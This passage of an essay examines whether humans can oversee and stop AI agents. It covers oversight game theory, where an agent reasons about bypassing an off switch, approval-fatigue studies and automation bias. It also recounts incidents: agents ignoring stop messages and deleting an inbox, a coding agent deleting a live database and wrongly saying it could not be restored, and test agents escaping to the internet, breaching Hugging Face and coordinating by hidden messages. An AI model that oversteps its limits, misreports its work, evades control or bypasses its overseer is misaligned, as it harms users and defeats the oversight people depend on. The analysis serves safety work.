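These calculations multiply the chances of success at each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. If all the models in the chain share a blind spot, one flaw could get past every overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel out.

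A company that keeps releasing stronger models would also have to repeat the process. If each round carried a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall to about 50% after 69 rounds. If each round instead had the two-step chain's 58% chance of success, that chance would fall to about 34% after two rounds. Engels and colleagues note that US safety standards call for fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours, so none of these chains comes close to the reliability that regulators expect of other dangerous technologies.

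### What chat ratings and role-play leave out

A Chatbot Arena rating records which answers people prefer, and they may prefer an answer for its tone or length. Engels and colleagues suspect that such preferences explain some of the deviations in their counting game. A rating based on chat is also weak evidence of how well a model works with tools over several hours or how fast it acts, and both matter a great deal to someone supervising a coding agent.

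The overseers in these games were also language models. Nobody measured a junior engineer's rating, with or without the tools she would use at work, so she can't know whether her agent is rated 40 points above her or 400. The best model on the team's list was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind today's leading systems.

A further weakness of Wargames is that the models only described their actions, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, determined what happened. The results therefore depend partly on what Gemini treated as plausible, and a model that writes a convincing plan may be unable to carry it out. Engels and colleagues got similar results when they changed the rules, including when they told Gemini to be strict. Adversaries' ratings stayed mostly constant as their general ability rose, according to the paper, but increased slowly according to the blog post, so it is unclear how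 much general ability helps an adversary in this game.

The adversaries misbehaved because they were prompted to, and one model refused to play Wargames. Engels and colleagues think training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but this was not feasible for many of the models they tested. The hidden changes in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, while a real attack might span many files. Oversight could therefore be harder in practice than in these games.

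But it could also be easier, because the games vary the overseer's ability without varying her powers in a comparable way. The auditor in Backdoor Code had to judge the program as she received it. In a company, she might be able to demand a repeat run, hold the change until a specialist had read it, or refuse any change too complicated for her to follow. Xu's monitors did much better once they could compare two runs. An overseer with such powers who is 400 points behind might do better than one without them who is 200 points behind, and these experiments can't show which a company should prefer.

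## Whether the overseer can stop the agent

Stopping an agent seems to take less skill than judging its work, since a novice can press an off switch as well as an expert can. But an agent that can operate computers may be able to disable the switch. Researchers have therefore asked when an agent would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

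Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to delete some old customer records. It estimates that deleting them has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the engineer and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20 because the company still needs them. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). Deferring to an overseer who never makes a mistake is worth 8, because she allows the deletion when it is useful and blocks it when it is harmful. The agent should therefore defer, even though it expects the deletion to do more good than harm.

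If the overseer errs with probability *q*, she sometimes blocks a useful deletion or allows a harmful one:

value of deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.2 × 20 × *q* = 8 − 12*q*

This is more than 4 only if *q* is less than one third. An agent that cared only about the engineer's interests would bypass her if she erred more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

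The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it can accept from its overseer.

| Agent's estimate that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which the agent should bypass her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This gives the parity view some support, because as an agent gets better at predicting what its overseer wants, it has less reason to wait for her, unless she improves too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how a robot that is too certain of a person's wishes, and knows she is irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off. Garber and others found in 2025 that private information can also lead a well-intentioned agent to resist shutdown.

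Assuming a constant error rate makes the arithmetic easy but probably understates how many mistakes the overseer can make before the agent would do better to bypass her. In the 2016 model, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If she behaves that way in the first example, she can block about 37% of useful deletions and allow about 26% of harmful ones before that point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Their model also assumes that the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

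### Why a stop needs enforcement

Voluntary deference depends on the overseer's competence, or at least on the agent's estimate of it, but an enforced stop does not. If an engineer can cut off the agent's access from a system the agent can't reach, she can stop it whether or not it expects her to be right.

Enforcement can improve the expected outcome even when the agent calculates that waiting is worse. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that the deletion is harmful, it expects a value of 4 from acting at once and 3.2 from waiting for an overseer who errs 40% of the time. But if the true chance is 60%, acting at once is worth −8, while waiting for the same overseer is worth −2.4. (Never deleting anything would be better still, at 0, but neither of them knows that.) The agent would bypass the overseer in this case because it wrongly believes that it is the better judge.

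An enforced stop therefore protects against an agent's overconfidence, which voluntary deference can't do. This strongly supports the backed-authority view, because the overseer in the example prevents most of the expected loss even though she is not very good at her job. She can stop the agent regardless of her competence, which now affects only how much good the stop does.

### The Oversight Game

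The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a working agent makes many. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a series of steps. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
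| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can't override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations in which forcing an agent to stop is impractical or impossible. They wanted to know when a person could safely let such an agent ask less often.

Their answer has two conditions. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives: when either player changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss equals the change in Φ. The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, concerns the rest of the person's payoff, U, which depends on the agent's behaviour but not on her own. U must not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. If the agent makes that switch in one situation, then

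change in the agent's value = ΔΦ

change in the person's value = ΔΦ + ΔU

If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, ΔΦ is at least 0. The second condition then makes ΔU at least 0, so the person can't be worse off either.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by acting alone. An engineer who shares this gain and also saves time worth 1 gains 4. But if the agent's questions were teaching her how the system works, and she instead loses learning worth 5, she ends up 2 worse off. The ask-burden assumption excludes this case, although it may be common among junior staff.

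A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Any gain for the agent is then a gain for the person by definition, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The guarantee depends on the designer's list of unsafe actions, and writing that list is much of the difficulty. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players whose interests differ. If the values the two players assign to each way of playing differ by at most δ, the person benefits whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone.

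In the first experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid where patches of lava had been added after the agent's training. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so it intervened by choosing a random safe move. The two learned by trial and error when to ask and when to oversee. The agent's rate of entering lava fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached its goal. By the end they were asking and overseeing on 28.2% of steps, down from about half.

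This is encouraging for the weak-monitor view, because the overseer prevented every accident even though she couldn't have done the task herself. But she recognised danger perfectly, and a junior engineer looking at an unfamiliar command may not.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a trade with no amount given. Two copies of a language model played the assistant and the person overseeing it. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The simulation made every risky step safe if the assistant asked and the simulated person oversaw. The results therefore show that two systems can learn when to check, but not how well a real person would check or how long they would stay attentive.

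### A stop message is only a request

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her saying she couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the computer that hosted it and ended its processes by hand.

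Yue had the right to decide, could see what was happening and knew more about AI than most overseers do. But until she reached the computer, she had no way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Her messages went to the same model that had already lost her original instruction. Tom's Hardware explains that an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, and that her large inbox probably filled it. The software then compressed the older text and dropped the instruction to wait for approval.

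Yue had tested the agent on a practice inbox for weeks without trouble, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). A trial of the agent, or of the stop, can miss a problem that appears only with real volumes of data. Several commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, "stop", which doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If they were right, she may have had an enforced stop available on her phone without knowing the exact word for it. Overseers need to practise with the real control before an emergency.

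Most of this account comes from Yue, and reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete emails.

### When the overseer finds out afterwards

Yue could watch her agent misbehave, but in July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin discovered only afterward that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his live company database. Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion happened on the ninth day of his project, during a freeze on all changes. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, and the AI Incident Database's *Replit* notes that he had repeated them.

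If the overseer stops the agent too late, she has to undo what it did. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin's agent told him restoring the data wouldn't work, but that he recovered it by hand. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. If an overseer asks the agent whether its mistake can be undone, she is relying on the system that just made the mistake. She needs a separate copy of the data and tested instructions for restoring it.

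Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company had separated development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separate databases and the planning mode limit what the agent can do, instead of relying on it to follow instructions. They also spare the overseer from having to react quickly. A quick reaction would hardly have helped at PocketOS, because the deletion happened so fast.

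### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted for days, so people had time to intervene. OpenAI was testing at the time how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the following sequence of events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
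| 27 June | Caused unusual activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | |
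| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access within OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

Responders began stopping the runs more than eight days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, and about six days after that intrusion had ended. They finally acted because of an alert about OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first but couldn't stop agents on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI, which could, didn't know that it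 needed to.

Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, one agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began, another agent completed the task that OpenAI had set it.

A lack of information is a weaker explanation for the decision on 27 June. Responders had linked the activity to the test and seen that agents were leaving each other messages, yet they let the run continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, which on-call staff had come across a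 week before.

An earlier stop might not have been enough. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. The power to approve a restart can therefore matter as much as the power to stop, and whoever approves a restart needs evidence that the cause of the problem is gone.

Much of this history rests on OpenAI's own account. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the advice of 27 June and the slow response of 19 July, which matter most for judging the overseers.

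OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure about an alert. Its monitoring system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

Pausing by default makes sense when a needless pause does far less harm than a missed attack. The new rule would have suited this incident, which unfolded over weeks, but an hour is far too long when a deletion takes nine seconds. Most of the plan was new or unfinished in August, so its performance in a real emergency is unknown.

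### More than one agent to stop

A stop button usually stops one run of one agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were using the same unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to METR findings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Halting any one of them would have made little difference, because the others had its messages and could continue its work.

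An agent's influence can also continue after it stops. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disable 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, but it found another copy running and shut that down on 29 July.

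An ordinary company can face a small version of this problem if its coding agent starts *sub-agents* to handle parts of the task. Ending the first agent's process may leave the sub-agents running with their own credentials. The engineer would need a list of everything the agent had started, including scheduled jobs and new accounts, and a way to stop all of it together. One approach is to give every sub-agent temporary credentials that stop working as soon as she cancels the first agent's. The company has to set this up before the agent starts work. OpenAI, which had hundreds of agents to deal with, is now developing tools to halt tests by type of task or agent.

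### Stopping in a safe state

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A train can usually stop on the track, but an aircraft in flight has to land first. OpenAI's security tests had an obvious safe state because nobody outside the company depended on them. An agent halfway through moving customer records has no safe state until it finishes or reverses the move.

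The off-switch game assumes that a safe state is always available, since switching the robot off is worth exactly 0. If stopping the agent in the first example did damage worth 5, deferring to a perfect overseer would be worth 7 instead of 8, and the agent should bypass her if she erred more than a fifth of the time. If the damage were 10, the threshold would be one ninth. When stopping does damage, the agent therefore has less reason to defer, and each mistaken stop harms the overseer more. The same difficulty affects Overman and Bayati's limit on how much performance a task loses through oversight, which covers a shutdown only if shutting down is close to the best available action.

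Designers can often create a safe state where none exists. Many databases can group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all, so stopping it halfway leaves the data as they were. For longer tasks, a company can save a copy of the work at regular intervals. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, it would complete all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. An engineer who stops it at the end may find a mistake near the beginning. If a copy was saved after every five steps, she can return to the last one made before the mistake instead of starting again.

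Some agents do work that has to continue after they stop. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a system in which agents investigate security warnings and pass only the serious ones to people. A wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker in. If the retailer stopped the agents, it would face the same two risks in every open case, so it should decide in advance whether to block or admit such traffic. It would also need analysts who could take over, because the thousands of warnings that led it to use agents would all go back to the analysts at once.

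## Whether people use the authority they hold

An overseer with a working stop button and a safe state to stop in may still let a harmful action through. She may miss the problem, or notice it and say nothing. The record can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Protecting her from an angry manager won't help if she never saw that the command was dangerous. Aviation has long experience with both failures, because an airliner carries a second pilot whose duties include catching the first one's mistakes.

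### Captains and first officers

An *authority gradient* is a difference in status or experience between two people. If it is steep, the junior person may not speak up. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had already cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. In 31 of the 37, somebody in the cockpit failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error.

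The Board counted 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers, who are second in command to the captain. In 53 cases, the unchallenged error was a cause of the accident. For example, one captain didn't relate his remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and his first officer didn't voice concern soon enough.

Crews let errors of judgment pass more often than errors of procedure. The Board linked 28 of the 51 tactical errors, such as continuing an unstable approach to the runway, to a failure to challenge, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors. If a captain forgets to switch on a piece of equipment, nobody can argue with the correction. If he ought to abandon a landing, the first officer has to decide that the captain's judgment is wrong and pick a moment to say so. The first officer may wait, hoping the captain will act, or worry that the captain will take the objection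 as a challenge to his authority. An engineer may similarly find it easier to reject a command that breaks a written rule than one that merely seems unwise.

These figures don't establish how often first officers keep quiet, because when a first officer speaks up and the captain listens, there is usually no accident to investigate. The Board also couldn't tell whether crew members had missed the errors or had seen them and said nothing. Inexperience may explain some of the failures, since more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the role.

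Airlines responded to such accidents with *crew resource management*, training that teaches crews to share information, question decisions and accept questions. The Board wanted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require it. The training seems to have improved attitudes, but the FAA warned that the effect tends to disappear without regular refresher courses.

The effect of crew resource management training on accidents is less clear. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not used the principles of crew resource management correctly. The review didn't compare trained crews with untrained ones, so it can't show how many accidents the training prevented. Sumwalt later presented the Board's figures again in *Inadequate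 Monitoring and Cross-checking*, under the subtitle "The Problem that Never Went Away".

### Authority gradients between people and AI

A captain usually has both higher rank and more experience than the first officer, whereas an engineer outranks her AI agent but may know less than it does.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two ways a steep authority gradient causes errors. The more capable party may overestimate what the other knows and give incomplete instructions, or the less capable party may not voice its doubts. The paper applies both to AI systems that delegate work to each other. It adds that an agent trained to follow instructions and please people may be reluctant to question a request, whether from a person or another agent.

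The paper also calls for "steeper authority gradients" when a task is irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company. This makes sense if the gradient applies to who decides and not to who may speak up, since steep gradients discourage people from speaking up. The engineer should have more control over a deletion than over a draft, but she needs the agent to warn her if she is about to approve a deletion by mistake. Elsewhere, the paper similarly says that agents should be assertive enough to challenge a human error and still accept a valid override.

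A steeper authority gradient gives the overseer more formal power, but it doesn't make her use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically. It warns that overseers can become similarly indifferent to an AI system's suggestions.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

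If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anybody is careless. To find out whether people are reviewing the commands, somebody has to slip in one that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

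Anthropic used this study to justify making the classifier the default in its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also worked in a test environment, and an engineer might read more carefully if the database belonged to her employer and she would have to explain its loss. But refusing wouldn't have delayed a product launch, so fear of a manager probably doesn't explain the testers' low refusal rate. Most of them probably didn't take in what they were approving.

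However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may do so because they would prefer a different design, so this doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. The rejection rate does suggest that people engage more with a few substantial choices than with a stream of small ones.

Some overseers give up their veto. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

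### When the recommendation is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several experiments on this bias in its TechDispatch issue *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

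Experienced radiologists can read a mammogram without help, but a wrong suggestion from the machine still misled them. This is a problem for the parity view, because an overseer's competence is of limited use if they don't apply it independently of the machine.

Explanations can make overseers' decisions worse. The EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can therefore persuade an overseer without giving her a way to check the recommendation.

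Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi review similar findings in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People sometimes treat fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they can fail, for example when an agent carries out a sensible plan badly.

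*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes how an agent could become more persuasive without anyone intending it. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, the agent learns to produce more of them. These make users less likely to review carefully, so their next approvals are even less informative. The paper presents this feedback loop as a risk and doesn't measure it with human overseers. The mechanism is plausible, though, because Kenton and colleagues saw a model learn to exploit a weak AI judge during training.

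### Advisers who could overrule the computer

Employment advisers in Poland had a clear right to overrule a machine. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change a person's category. According to the EDPS, they often couldn't use this power effectively, for several reasons:

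- They had too many cases and too little training.
- They had no clear guidelines on when or how to override the system.
- The system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess.
- Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The advisers therefore had formal authority but lacked much of what they needed to exercise it. The example supports the backed-authority view, but protection from managers would not by itself have given an overworked adviser the time to study a case or the information to know that the category was wrong. The EDPS account doesn't establish which obstacle mattered most.

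Employers can influence overseers without prohibiting anything. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

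### Losing the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They build on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Their argument is roughly that as an agent takes over routine work, its overseer has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and solve problems herself. Her skills fade, and she loses track of what the system is doing. She then has to step in mainly in rare and difficult cases, which demand the most skill. Someone who starts her career supervising agents may never acquire these skills. A junior engineer who has never restored a database by hand will struggle to judge whether an agent's recovery plan will work.

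The evidence for skill loss among people who oversee agents is still thin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on automation in other fields, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these directly measures how well an engineer catches dangerous commands before and after a year of supervising an agent.

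Some evidence points the other way. The people who approve 97% of an agent's commands also reject 39% of its plans, so using the agent has not made them passive about everything. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an unreliable chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working without it. Neither result comes from following the same people over a long period, so neither rules out a slow loss of skill.

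The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which is too fast for a loss of expertise, so fatigue or habit is a more likely cause. The cause matters because a tired engineer may recover after a break, while one who has forgotten how the database works needs retraining.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. That pace is a good reason not to wait for people to adapt, but it doesn't show that they never will.

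### Responsibility without power

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the *moral crumple zone* after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. The term describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns companies against adding human experts to a chain of AI agents merely to take on liability.

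*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, applies the idea to AI agents. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing how well coding agents handle ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average the results across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures were within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

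Another error was even harder to see. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

These researchers had the expertise to recognise a bad method, and finding such errors was their job. A scientist using the agent to meet a deadline might approve the same result and later be held responsible for it. Overseers can rarely check everything. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

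The laboratory cases show how an agent's mistakes can escape a competent reviewer, but they don't show anyone taking the blame, so the moral crumple zone is only a possibility there. Responsibility was more complicated in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, the NTSB found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to ensure she was supervising the car. She had some power to intervene, but Uber was relying on her attention without an adequate way to detect when it lapsed.

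Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and to give those people the time and training to do so. They also want organisations to treat this work as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

### Fewer requests

Asking for approval less often has the best evidence behind it, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Its testers refused more of the dangerous commands when they had seen fewer requests. But even early in a session they missed about 83% of them, so other safeguards have to catch most dangerous commands.

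Anthropic's solution is to let the classifier decide on most commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved commands by hand and in 2.4% of those in which the classifier decided. A model graded the harm. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

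The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes that routine actions go ahead without interruption, while uncertain or critical ones require the overseer to do more, such as writing down her reasons for approving. But an overseer who sees only the hard cases gets less practice on the easy ones.

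### A second reviewer

Adding a second person still leaves most dangerous commands uncaught if both are inattentive. If each catches 13.6% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch about 25%. The combined rate will be lower if they tend to miss the same things, as two colleagues who work on the same project at the same time of day may well do. Each may also assume that the other is checking.

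A person and a classifier should complement each other better, since they work in different ways. Anthropic's figures make it possible to calculate how much they overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every command. A reviewer who saw only a few selected commands might do much better, but this experiment didn't test that.

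Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from having its work approved. As a second reviewer, an engineer from another team would meet this condition more easily than a colleague with the same deadline.

### Protected refusal

The evidence for protecting people who refuse is mostly indirect. In Poland, managers stopped some advisers from using their powers. In Australia, an automated system called Robodebt sent welfare recipients debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

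These cases show that pressure from above can make a veto useless, but they don't show how many more errors people would catch if their employer removed the pressure. The EDPS argues that overseers can use their judgment only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. Whatever the law requires, a company can promise not to penalise an engineer for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. It should also remove targets that penalise her indirectly, such as a daily quota of approvals.

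Anthropic's experiment suggests that protecting reviewers who refuse has limits. Its testers apparently had little to fear from refusing, and most still approved the dangerous command. Protection helps people who have noticed a problem, so a company needs to find out how often its reviewers notice one.

### Practice

The NTSB recommended that airlines let pilots practise challenging each other in a flight simulator. It suggested telling the pilot at the controls to make a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot would have to catch it. The Board acknowledged that this could make the exercise less realistic or teach bad habits, but thought the benefits would outweigh these risks. It based its recommendation on the pattern of errors in past accidents, not on a trial of the training.

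A software company could do the same by occasionally showing an engineer a dangerous command that can't run. If she approves it, she learns immediately what she missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls such planted errors *canaries* and suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that employers might use the results to evaluate staff. An engineer who expects that may start refusing anything unusual to protect her score, which would make her refusals less informative.

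Canaries test attention, but overseers also need to keep up the underlying skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that an agent would normally do, even though this is less efficient. The junior engineer could restore a test database from its backup by hand every few months. The FAA's experience with refresher courses suggests that doing it once would not be enough.

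## What law and company rules demand of the overseer

Companies can train and protect their overseers voluntarily, and European law will require some to do so. The main rules are in the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and its AI Act. Both call for a human reviewer with authority over the decision, but they don't require her to match the system's ability.

These rules mainly protect people a system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. Most of them probably wouldn't cover a coding agent that tidies up a database. But courts and regulators have had to decide when a reviewer's authority is real and what counts as evidence of it, and the junior engineer's employer faces the same questions.

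### When a person's review counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one such decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

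Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the system decides. European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes their central requirement that the reviewer have the "authority and competence to change the decision". The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

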